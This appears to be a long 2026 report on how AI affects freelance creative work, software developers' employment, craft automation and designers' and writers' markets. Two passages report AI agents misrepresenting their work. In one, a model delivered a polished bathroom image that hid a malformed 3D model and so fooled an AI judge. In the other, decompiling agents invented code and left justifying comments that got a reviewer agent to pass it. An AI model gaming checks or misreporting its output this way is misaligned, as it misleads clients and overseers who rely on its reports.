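In 2025 many failures were crude. Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, drew people and objects out of basic shapes, or produced several views of a house that didn't match. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, lists poor quality as the most common problem, affecting 46 per cent of the work. It lists 36 per cent as incomplete and 18 per cent as including corrupt or unusable files.

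By the time of Fable 5, the faults were more like those of a weak professional. The Center for AI Safety looked closely at three of its projects: a 3D model of an engagement ring, a one-minute animated advert for a tree-care company, and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. All three were clearly better than earlier models' attempts, but none would have been accepted as finished work. The prongs holding the ring's stone, for example, were crudely rounded. Fable 5 also could not transcribe music or playtest a fast-moving video game, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Fable 5.2 has since completed more than twice as many projects and may now pass some of these too, but Anthropic gives only its overall score.

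AI agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken a person many hours as on quick ones, and perhaps slightly more often. An illustrator could therefore lose a week-long commission to AI even if a musician keeps one that takes an afternoon.

In 2025 the first kinds of project that AI agents completed successfully were mostly creative, including logos, adverts, sound effects and audio mixing, which fits poorly with the bottleneck theory. Agents had more trouble with architecture and game development because they could not reliably look at what they had built and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, such as articles for websites, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Fable 5.2's 59 per cent failure rate is therefore not evidence that writers' work resists automation.

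### What a finished brief leaves out

A high score on this test would not mean that AI could replace a designer. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team or conversation with a client, and they told agents not to ask questions. The freelancers who had finished the projects also supplied the briefs, so someone had already found out what each client wanted.

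Working out what the client wants is a large part of the job for many designers. A café owner may ask for something modern, reject the first three logos, and realise from seeing them that she wants something old-fashioned. An agent that gets 41 per cent of finished briefs right might do much worse with her. But it might also do better than expected, because it could quickly show her many more logos.

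The comparison is also harsh on AI because each agent is judged against a professional whose own work is the standard and so scores 100 per cent by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first, so an ordinary human freelancer might score well below 100. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore does not mean that AI is 41.3 per cent as good as a person.

Judging the work has also proved hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched the human evaluators'. But it passed far too much of newer models' work, including 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.3 per cent that people passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Catching this meant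 opening the 3D model in the right software, which the judge could not do reliably.

The Center for AI Safety blames this more on poor use of software than on poor taste, which weakens it as evidence for the old claim that machines cannot recognise value. The judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order, which weakens it further. If the Center is right, the problem should shrink as agents get better at using professional programs. Until then, a client needs someone who can tell whether a design is sound or only looks convincing.

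### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Programming is a good test of how much depends on checking, because software can often check a program automatically. In autumn 2026 hobbyists used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job called decompilation. Buyers get a version that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Decompilation works backwards from this to readable code, which lets people modify an old game or move it to a new machine.

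Reverse engineering a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a website for these projects, announced its closure on 15 October because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said recent models such as GPT-6 Astra follow complex directions much better and write natural code when given enough guidance. Encounter also complained of opportunists who used AI to rush out barely functional versions of games that volunteers were still working on.

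According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, volunteers had already spent five or six years decompiling many of the games in the headlines, and AI was largely finishing the last part. Saying that AI cut the work from years to weeks therefore overstates what it did alone. It was still a substantial achievement, because such projects had tended to stall near the end.

Decompilation suits AI because the result can be checked automatically against the original program. In the strictest kind, the new source code must produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte. An agent can therefore rewrite a piece of code, test it, and try again for hours without anyone looking at the result.

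*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what happened without such a check. Heumann and his collaborators had three agents decompile a first-person shooter and a fourth review the results. After a month the agents had decompiled about 80 per cent of the game, and it started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they thought unnecessary. The reviewer often let these changes through because the other agents had left comments in the code justifying them.

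Heumann concluded that his team had never properly defined what counted as correct. They needed an automatic test to compare each piece of rebuilt code with the original and return a pass or a fail. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83 per cent of its functions, the small units of a program, now match the original exactly.

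Nesta's argument that machines do well when someone can specify a problem and measure the result fits this case very well. A new game has no original to match. Agents can test whether it runs, but a person still has to decide whether it is fun, and an agent that struggles to play a fast game will struggle to judge one. Most commercial programming can be only partly tested. A test can confirm that a payment went through, but not whether customers find the checkout confusing.

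The same limit applies to the AI-made clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs that appeared that autumn. Koebler describes the clones as mostly functional, but their makers could copy decisions that had taken Adobe's and Microsoft's designers years to reach. The clones show that software has become much easier to build once somebody has worked out what it should do.

### Whether the results are original

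The freelance test does not require originality, and clients who buy a logo or a product video may not need it. Researchers have tested originality separately, mostly with short exercises and older models. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas were more original on average, partly because people gave more poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'.

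This is weak evidence about creative jobs, because listing uses for a candle is unlike the work those jobs involve. It does undermine the claim that software cannot produce ideas people consider original. The result for the best humans is also less reassuring than the title suggests, because the chatbots in the study are now several generations old and most working designers would not rank first for originality in a group of 256 people.

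In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by writers who could see up to five AI ideas about 8 per cent more novel than those by writers without help. Less creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained little. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted stories were.

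Both findings can be true because each reader judged a story without knowing how many others resembled it. A café owner might likewise be happy with an AI-assisted logo until other cafés on the street had similar ones. Better models may not solve this, since the resemblance comes partly from many people asking the same model for ideas. The similarity could leave room for designers whose work looks different, provided customers notice, though they probably wouldn't with a plumber's invoice template.

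### Machines that replace the hand process

The freelance test excludes physical work, but one of its projects involved designing a physical object, an engagement ring. The client wanted an existing design changed to hold a differently shaped stone. If AI produced a perfect 3D model, a workshop could print it in wax and cast it in gold. Printing replaces carving the wax by hand, without a machine having to use a carving tool, but a jeweller would usually still set the stone and finish the metal.

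Most automation in the crafts has used different methods from those of hand workers. A knitting machine forms loops on rows of hooked needles rather than copying the movements of a person with two needles. In 1995, the Japanese company Shima Seiki introduced machines that knit an entire jumper in one piece, which removes the job of sewing the parts together. Clay printers build a pot by squeezing out a thin coil in layers rather than throwing the pot on a wheel.

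Cabinetmakers compete with computer-controlled (CNC) routers, which move a spinning cutter along a path calculated from a drawing. The round cutter leaves rounded inside corners where a chisel would leave square ones, so furniture makers either design joints with rounded corners or square them afterwards. Companies have sold these routers for decades, so a cabinetmaker who makes standard kitchen units can lose customers to a machine that has no dexterity.

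Some robots that look like craftsmen also belong with these machines. In Carrara, Italy, the company Robotor uses robotic arms to carve marble statues from digital models, which already specify what each statue should look like. Its co-founder Giacomo Massari has said that the machine does about 99 per cent of the work and people do the finishing. The arm moves rather like a sculptor's, but it holds a spinning cutter and follows a calculated path, much as a router does.

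Frey and Osborne may have been roughly right about cabinetmakers for the wrong reason, since manual skill often doesn't matter in a factory. It matters more in repairing a warped drawer, where a person has to measure, cut and try again.

### Robots that handle materials as people do

Sewing shows why imitating the hand is difficult. The sewing machine automated the stitch in the nineteenth century, but a person still has to line up the cloth and guide it under the needle. Cloth stretches, slips and folds, so it may not stay where a robot puts it. In 2016 the inventor Jonathan Zornow got an industrial robot to sew a T-shirt by stiffening the fabric with a plastic that washes out in water, which avoided the problem of handling soft cloth.

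The American company SoftWear Automation used cameras to track fabric and machinery to move it flat across a table. In 2017 its customer Tianyuan Garments projected that each production line would make a T-shirt every 22 seconds. A bespoke jacket is much harder to make than a simple, mass-produced garment, because a tailor shapes flat cloth around a particular customer's shoulders and adjusts it after seeing how it hangs.

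General-purpose robots have made more progress with soft and irregular objects. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. Letting a robot learn from its own attempts more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. These skills would be useful in a tailor's or potter's assistant, though folding a shirt takes far less precision than setting a sleeve, and a badly folded shirt can simply be folded again.

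Language models are also getting better at controlling robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Software that can plan a robot's movements removes one obstacle to using robots in small workshops, where nobody has time to program every new piece. But simulated tasks are much easier than working with wet clay or oak with a hidden knot. Robots also need hands that can sense how hard they are pressing, which a better language model does not provide.

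A cheap machine that makes attractive bowls is a bigger threat to potters than a robot that uses a wheel. The robot would have to master clay that changes as it dries, only to make something factories can already produce in a mould. A robot would be much more useful for repairs and one-off pieces, which moulds and routers handle badly, but each of those jobs is different and few pay enough to justify an expensive robot.

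## What has happened to software developers

Software development is the clearest test of whether exposure to AI leads to job losses. In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated application developers about as safe from automation as painters. By 2026 computer programmers had the highest observed exposure to AI of any occupation, and AI agents could do many programming tasks largely unsupervised. Yet the United States has more developers than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. So far, the people who have lost out are mostly those looking for their first job.

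### How developers differ from programmers

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need, design the software and plan how its parts will fit together, while programmers write, modify and test the code. Some developers also write code, and in *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) say they think most do. Developers' own descriptions of their duties suggest that they do more coding than O\*NET's task list indicates.

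Developers held about 1.72 million jobs in 2025 and had a median salary of $135,980, against $100,390 for programmers and $50,980 for all workers. Developers' median salary rose by 2.2 per cent before inflation, from $133,080 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of jobs grew slowly, by about 1.4 per cent, whereas mass replacement would have reduced it.

The Bureau projects that developers' employment will grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. It expects companies to need more software for AI, robots, connected devices and computer security. Its previous projection, which O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* still lists, was for 16 per cent growth from 2024 to 2034. The expected gain has shrunk from about 268,000 jobs to 175,000.

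The Bureau's previous projections showed a 6 per cent fall for programmers, which fits the idea that AI threatens people who write code more than people who decide what to build. But AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the job title has been in decline for decades, as Bessen (2026) notes in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. A company that once advertised for a programmer may now advertise for a developer who does much the same work.

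### More developers, but slower growth

Bessen, an economist at Boston University, estimates that the United States had a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His total is much higher than the Bureau's, probably because it comes from a survey in which people describe their own jobs. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, Lemire (2026) also finds that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

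Growth has slowed sharply, however. Crane and Soto studied a wider group they call coders, which includes developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators. Coder employment grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since.

A slump in the technology industry could have caused this even without AI. To allow for that, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coder employment in each industry had grown at the same rate as employment of everyone else there. For example, if banks employed 2 per cent more of their other staff but no more coders, the 2 per cent difference would be attributed to something specific to coders. After this adjustment, coder employment was still growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. If that gap had lasted from late 2022 to early 2026, there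 would have been roughly a tenth fewer coders than otherwise.

The adjustment assumes that an ordinary slump affects coders and their colleagues equally. If companies had hired too many coders in particular during the pandemic, a later correction would look like an effect of AI.

The slowdown was worst in industries where more than a tenth of the workers are coders. Coder employment there had been growing by about 6 per cent a year, then stopped growing. In other industries, such as banking, coder employment stayed close to its pre-pandemic trend. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a developer's analysis of public data, reports that the total workforce in computer systems design, the industry that employs the most developers, also shrank, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. A developer looking for work may therefore do better at a bank than at a software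 contractor.

### The rebound in job adverts

Demand for developers has recently picked up. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American software development postings had grown by almost 15 per cent since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in late February 2025, while total postings had fallen by 7 per cent. Across occupations, postings between May 2025 and May 2026 generally recovered most in those most exposed to AI, which had seen the largest falls since 2022.

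The rebound in software postings counts against the prediction that coding agents will quickly replace developers. But Indeed's researchers caution that its timing does not show that AI caused it, and it started from a very low point. Software postings were still about 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall had returned to their February 2020 level.

Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in software postings in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37 per cent, with some overlap between the two groups. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that senior roles already made up 69.3 per cent of software postings in early 2026, compared with about 14 per cent of postings nationwide. Senior and less senior software postings must therefore have grown at similar rates, so beginners' share of the postings was small but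 not shrinking much.

Hiring has fallen even though technology companies are advertising more engineering jobs. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, openings for engineers at technology companies have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to recruit. Some of the adverts may also be for jobs that companies do not intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate from the recruiting software company Greenhouse that 18 to 22 per cent of the postings on its platform were for such jobs.

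Even the growth in openings has stalled at technology companies. Rachitsky found only 2.5 per cent more engineering openings than a year earlier, and fewer than in March. Pallás found that software postings on Indeed, which covers all kinds of employers, were still rising in October. The difference may reflect the shift towards employers outside the technology industry also seen in the employment figures.

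Hiring can halve without employment falling if fewer people leave. Suppose a company has 100 developers and 20 leave each year. It has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 8 leave, it can hire 10 and still grow. That suits the developers who already work there, but graduates have half as many openings to apply for.

### What payroll records show about young workers

The best evidence on beginners comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They followed companies that used ADP's payroll service every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these companies employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The researchers ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into fifths.

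Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which include software development, fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline gap of 19 per cent is the fall in the exposed group relative to the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened during the rebound in software job postings. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

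Companies created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

The figures for young developers alone look similar. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from 2024, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Over the same period the number of older developers grew.

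ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. In its payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is national, it fell by only 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where a large share of developers work, the falls nearly match, at 23 and 21 per cent. The payroll findings are therefore more reliable for developers than for young workers in general.

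Anthropic found a weaker version of the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Each month, about 2 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in occupations with no observed exposure to AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT appeared was 14 per cent lower than the 2022 rate.

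That result is barely statistically significant, and it covers all highly exposed occupations, not just software. The people who weren't hired might have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university. The result is still useful because it comes from different data, and Anthropic found no such fall among workers over 25.

New graduates are struggling to find work. The unemployment rate for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering was about 7.1 per cent, according to Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). The rate is high partly because so many students chose these subjects during the coding boom, but a surplus of graduates cannot explain why fewer young developers have jobs.

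### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

The timing of the downturn is the best reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Pallás found that American software job postings peaked at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level on 28 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. More than half of the eventual fall came before the release, so AI chatbots cannot have caused that part.

Higher interest rates are an obvious possible explanation. Starting in March 2022, the Federal Reserve raised rates from almost zero to 5.33 per cent in about a year and a half. Software projects cost money before they earn any, so companies are less willing to start them when borrowing is expensive.

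Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed.

| Allowing for | Relative change in employment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
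| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, which kept growing after rates had peaked. But this test is less convincing for developers than for other workers. The estimates of sensitivity to interest rates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, such as construction, so they may miss how much rising rates hurt software companies.

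Education matters much more. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so it is hard to tell whether AI is hurting young workers or whether something else that affects graduates is, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, and exposure to AI made less difference. But adjusting for education may hide part of AI's effect, because language models are especially good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach.

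Over-hiring is a better explanation for software than for most occupations. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* reports that software had the biggest boom and bust in vacancies of any sector. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the over-hiring explanation by noting that, relative to young workers in the least exposed occupations, those in exposed occupations had already lost their pandemic gains by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018 and 2019 level. That is a good answer for exposed occupations as a group, but software was still coming down from an unusually large boom in late 2022, so its correction may have lasted longer.

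A tax change also made developers more expensive. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Under this rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers could owe tax on most of that money, where previously it would have had no taxable profit. Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. Pallás could not find a serious study of the rule's effect on hiring. The reversal may have helped job postings recover, but they had started to rise before it.

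Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to both the tax and over-hiring objections by repeating their analysis without computer occupations, and then separately without technology firms. The gap among young workers hardly changes in either test. This is strong evidence that the gap exists outside software, but it cannot explain why young developers lost ground, because the first test removes them from the data.

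Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attribute the steep fall in young developers' employment to several causes in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). When they allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became significant only in 2024. Anthropic's hiring figures also start to diverge that year. AI is therefore a much more plausible cause of what has happened since 2024 than of the slump in 2022 and 2023. The 2024 date is uncertain, however, because the estimates that allow for changes within firms have become more sensitive to the choice of method since the researchers revised their data.

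### Why beginners can lose out while jobs grow

The simplest explanation for the growth in total employment is that demand for software is elastic, so customers buy much more of it when prices fall. Bessen estimates that output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. He estimates that total software output grows by about 9.3 per cent a year. At the recent rate of productivity growth, the number of developers would have to rise by about 3 per cent a year to sustain that growth in output (1.093 / 1.06 ≈ 1.03).

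These figures do not prove that falling prices caused the growth in output. Companies might have bought more software anyway, as phones and cars came to depend on it. Customers also had two decades to find uses for the extra software, because output per developer rose by 150 per cent gradually between 2003 and 2025. AI could bring a similar increase much faster. Crane and Soto think employment is more likely to benefit in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

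If Bessen is right, total employment will keep growing until customers have most of the software they want. He compares this with cloth, where falling prices increased employment for over a century until demand levelled off. He also assumes that people will still have to design software and check that it works. AI is already doing more of the other work. According to Tech Times UK, GitHub, a site where developers share code, reported in October 2026 that AI agents were involved in one in three proposed code changes, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

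Elastic demand does not explain why beginners have fared so much worse than their older colleagues. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a possible reason in their 2025 paper *Expertise*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some needing more expertise than others. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and those who can may earn more. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so pay may fall.

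If AI writes routine code and leaves people to plan complicated systems, experienced developers become more valuable, and beginners who were hired to write that code become harder to employ. By Autor and Thompson's argument, there should then be fewer but better-paid developers. The current market looks more like this case than one in which AI also learns to plan the systems. In that second case, people with little training could do the remaining work, and developers' pay should fall.

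Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, whom Anthropic cites, make a more encouraging argument about partly automated jobs. In their "O-ring" model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, improving one part of a product adds more value when the other parts are good. Suppose an app's value is the quality of its design times the quality of its code. If the code scores 0.5, raising the design score by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the app's value. If AI lifts the code to 0.9, the same improvement in design adds 0.09. The developer can also use the time she saves on coding to improve the design.

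On this account, developers could stay in demand, and even earn more, until AI can do the last of their important tasks. Employment might then fall quickly, so steady employment today would not reliably predict later employment. AI may already be able to do every important task of a beginner who only writes code to someone else's design.

Pay ought to help decide between these explanations, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have so far found little difference in base pay growth between more and less exposed occupations. Young developers' pay did grow somewhat faster than older developers' for a while after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because companies had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. Employers may be slow to change salaries, and the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

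What experienced workers have learned on the job may also protect them. A developer might know why a company's payment system fails every December, for example, and that may not be written down anywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. They also found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. After allowing for education, only the second pattern remains statistically significant.

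But she had to start as a beginner to learn it. If companies keep hiring so few beginners, experienced developers will eventually become scarce and expensive. That will give companies a reason to train beginners again, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

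## What has happened to designers, illustrators and writers

Most developers have an employer, and employers have reacted to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Many designers, illustrators and writers sell finished work one job at a time, so a client can stop buying from them without dismissing anyone. In the United States, 65 per cent of writers and authors are self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*. Salaried jobs are also slower to show the effects of AI. They usually include meetings and emails as well as the work AI can do, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Freelancers have clearly lost work since 2022, especially in routine writing, while the evidence on salaried work is mixed.

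### Freelancers before and after ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers in the occupations AI was most likely to affect with those in other occupations, before and after the new tools came out. If writers' earnings fell by 8 per cent after ChatGPT's release and other freelancers' fell by 3 per cent, for example, they would attribute the 5-point difference to ChatGPT. They assumed that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, as they roughly had before the release.

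After ChatGPT appeared, writers, editors and proofreaders on the platform got 2 per cent fewer jobs each month and earned 5.2 per cent less. After the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, designers, image editors and artists got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 per cent less. The two groups faced different tools at different times, so a single slump on the platform is unlikely to explain both results.

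The 2 per cent figure probably understates the loss. A writer's chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did get work took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs, which together imply a fall of about 14 per cent (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86). The 2 per cent figure comes from a mathematical transformation that allows for months without jobs, but the result can't be read as an ordinary percentage when most months have no jobs, as was the case here. Hui and colleagues also had data only on profiles still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already given up.

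Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record reduced freelancers' losses, whether measured by past earnings, number of jobs, success rate, hourly rate or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. The most successful freelancers may even have lost more, though many of these differences were not statistically significant. They had kept their prices high, and AI may have helped weaker competitors catch up. Part of the pattern may also arise because freelancers who rarely find work have little to lose.

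Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who is AI replacing?* that, within eight months of ChatGPT's release, freelance postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21 per cent compared with postings for jobs that needed more manual skill. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports that the study covered 1.4 million listings and that postings for writing fell most. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025).

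Freelance translators also lost work after ChatGPT's release. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes a study that compared them with freelance web developers between May 2022 and October 2023. The translators completed fewer tasks after the release, and their average earnings fell. Some freelancers did better by offering services that used AI. However, according to the review, freelance platforms cover only a small part of the labour market, and mostly short contracts with individuals.

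### What clients have bought since

The first studies ended in 2023, when AI tools were far weaker. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) covers Upwork up to the first half of 2026. The table shows how the share of postings in five categories changed from a year earlier. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Category | Share of postings, first half of 2026 | Change in share (percentage points) | Relative change in share |
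|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.27% | −0.57 | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.41% | −0.10 | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 | −1% |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 | +16% |

Writers' share of jobs is still falling quickly, three years after the first large drop. Graphic designers have kept almost the same share, but the number of design jobs could still have fallen if the total fell. Upwork postings fell overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, and postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast.

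The growth in video suggests that clients still pay for work that takes several tools and a lot of assembly. Chin and colleagues found that projects involving AI were also larger. Fixed budgets were about 52 per cent higher than for other projects in the same line of work, and freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, though hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people think AI creates freelance work. Their comparison also can't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with ambitious projects may be more likely to want AI.

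Payment records suggest a much steeper decline. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, which manages business expenses. Freelance marketplaces' share of firms' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

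These figures probably exaggerate the effect of AI. Stevens included only firms that were already using the marketplaces in the first half of 2022. Companies often hire a freelancer for a single project, so many of these firms would have stopped hiring there anyway, and firms that started later are not in the data to replace them. The figures cover programming and other services as well as design and writing.

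Firms that had relied most on freelancers spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from marketplace spending. This doesn't mean that AI did the same work for 3 per cent of the price, because some firms may have dropped the work and others may have given it to employees who use AI, whose time the figures exclude.

### When image sites let AI pictures in

Stock-image marketplaces can show whether AI attracts new buyers or only takes existing ones from human creators. In December 2022 a large marketplace began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it barred AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used brand images as a comparison group. They tracked images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands such as Starbucks and Chanel.

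Goldberg presented newer estimates in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| Measure | Effect of admitting AI images |
|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% |
| Images produced without AI | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −29% |
| Total sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |

Buyers wanted many more images, but people who worked without AI did not benefit. The number of these people and their total sales fell by about the same proportion, so those who stayed probably sold roughly as many images each as before. The fall in sales came mostly from people leaving, though some of them may have started using AI instead. Others may have moved into branded images, where AI could not be used, in which case the actual losses were smaller than measured.

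The people who left seem to have been the weaker sellers. Goldberg estimated that the quality of images made without AI rose by 2 per cent. The 2025 version of the study measured quality with a model that predicted which images would sell, based on what buyers had chosen before AI images arrived.

Goldberg and Lam found that the variety of new images rose by 28 to 35 per cent. The newer analysis found that AI images were heavily concentrated in a narrow range of characteristics, and that people responded by making images outside that range. But the earlier version also found that AI took over most completely in markets for obscure subjects. A photographer who specialises in an obscure subject may therefore be less safe than one whose pictures look unlike anyone else's.

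Artists lost less ground to AI in pictures of people than in other pictures. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be hard to provide for an AI-generated face. If that explains the difference, the legal requirement protected these artists more than their skill did.

Existing artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing anime and manga art, mostly refused to use AI. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that fewer than 0.5 per cent of them adopted it after NovelAI released an image generator for this style in October 2022. A month after the release, however, AI images made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. The generator could draw a character once but struggled to keep her hair and clothes the same from panel to panel.

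Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3 per cent among those who linked to sites where they sold subscriptions or other work. Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matters because illustrators turn attention into paying subscribers. The losses were larger for illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favoured. The illustrators most exposed to this competition began to avoid the subjects AI users liked and to draw characters from more franchises.

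Uploads are not a measure of income, because an illustrator who posts less may be keeping more work for paying subscribers. The comic artists' advantage came from the fact that the 2022 software was poor at keeping a character consistent, and newer models are much better at it.

Human artists gained in one early study. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that after image generators appeared, average prices fell on a platform where customers commission art, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue. Most of the new demand came from individuals with simple needs. Established artists benefited most, and newcomers using AI did not take over their market. The gain may not have lasted, because some customers with simple needs can now get a good enough picture directly from a chatbot.

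### Salaried designers and writers

Design openings at technology companies have fallen to a record low, according to Rachitsky's November 2026 analysis of more than 9,000 companies worldwide. A general slump in technology hiring cannot explain this, because openings since the start of 2023 have risen by 43 per cent for engineers and by 56 per cent for product managers, who decide what a product should do. Product managers and engineers may be using AI to mock up screens that they once had to ask a designer for, but vacancy counts can't confirm this. The counts are also a poor guide to demand for illustrators and packaging designers, few of whom work for technology companies.

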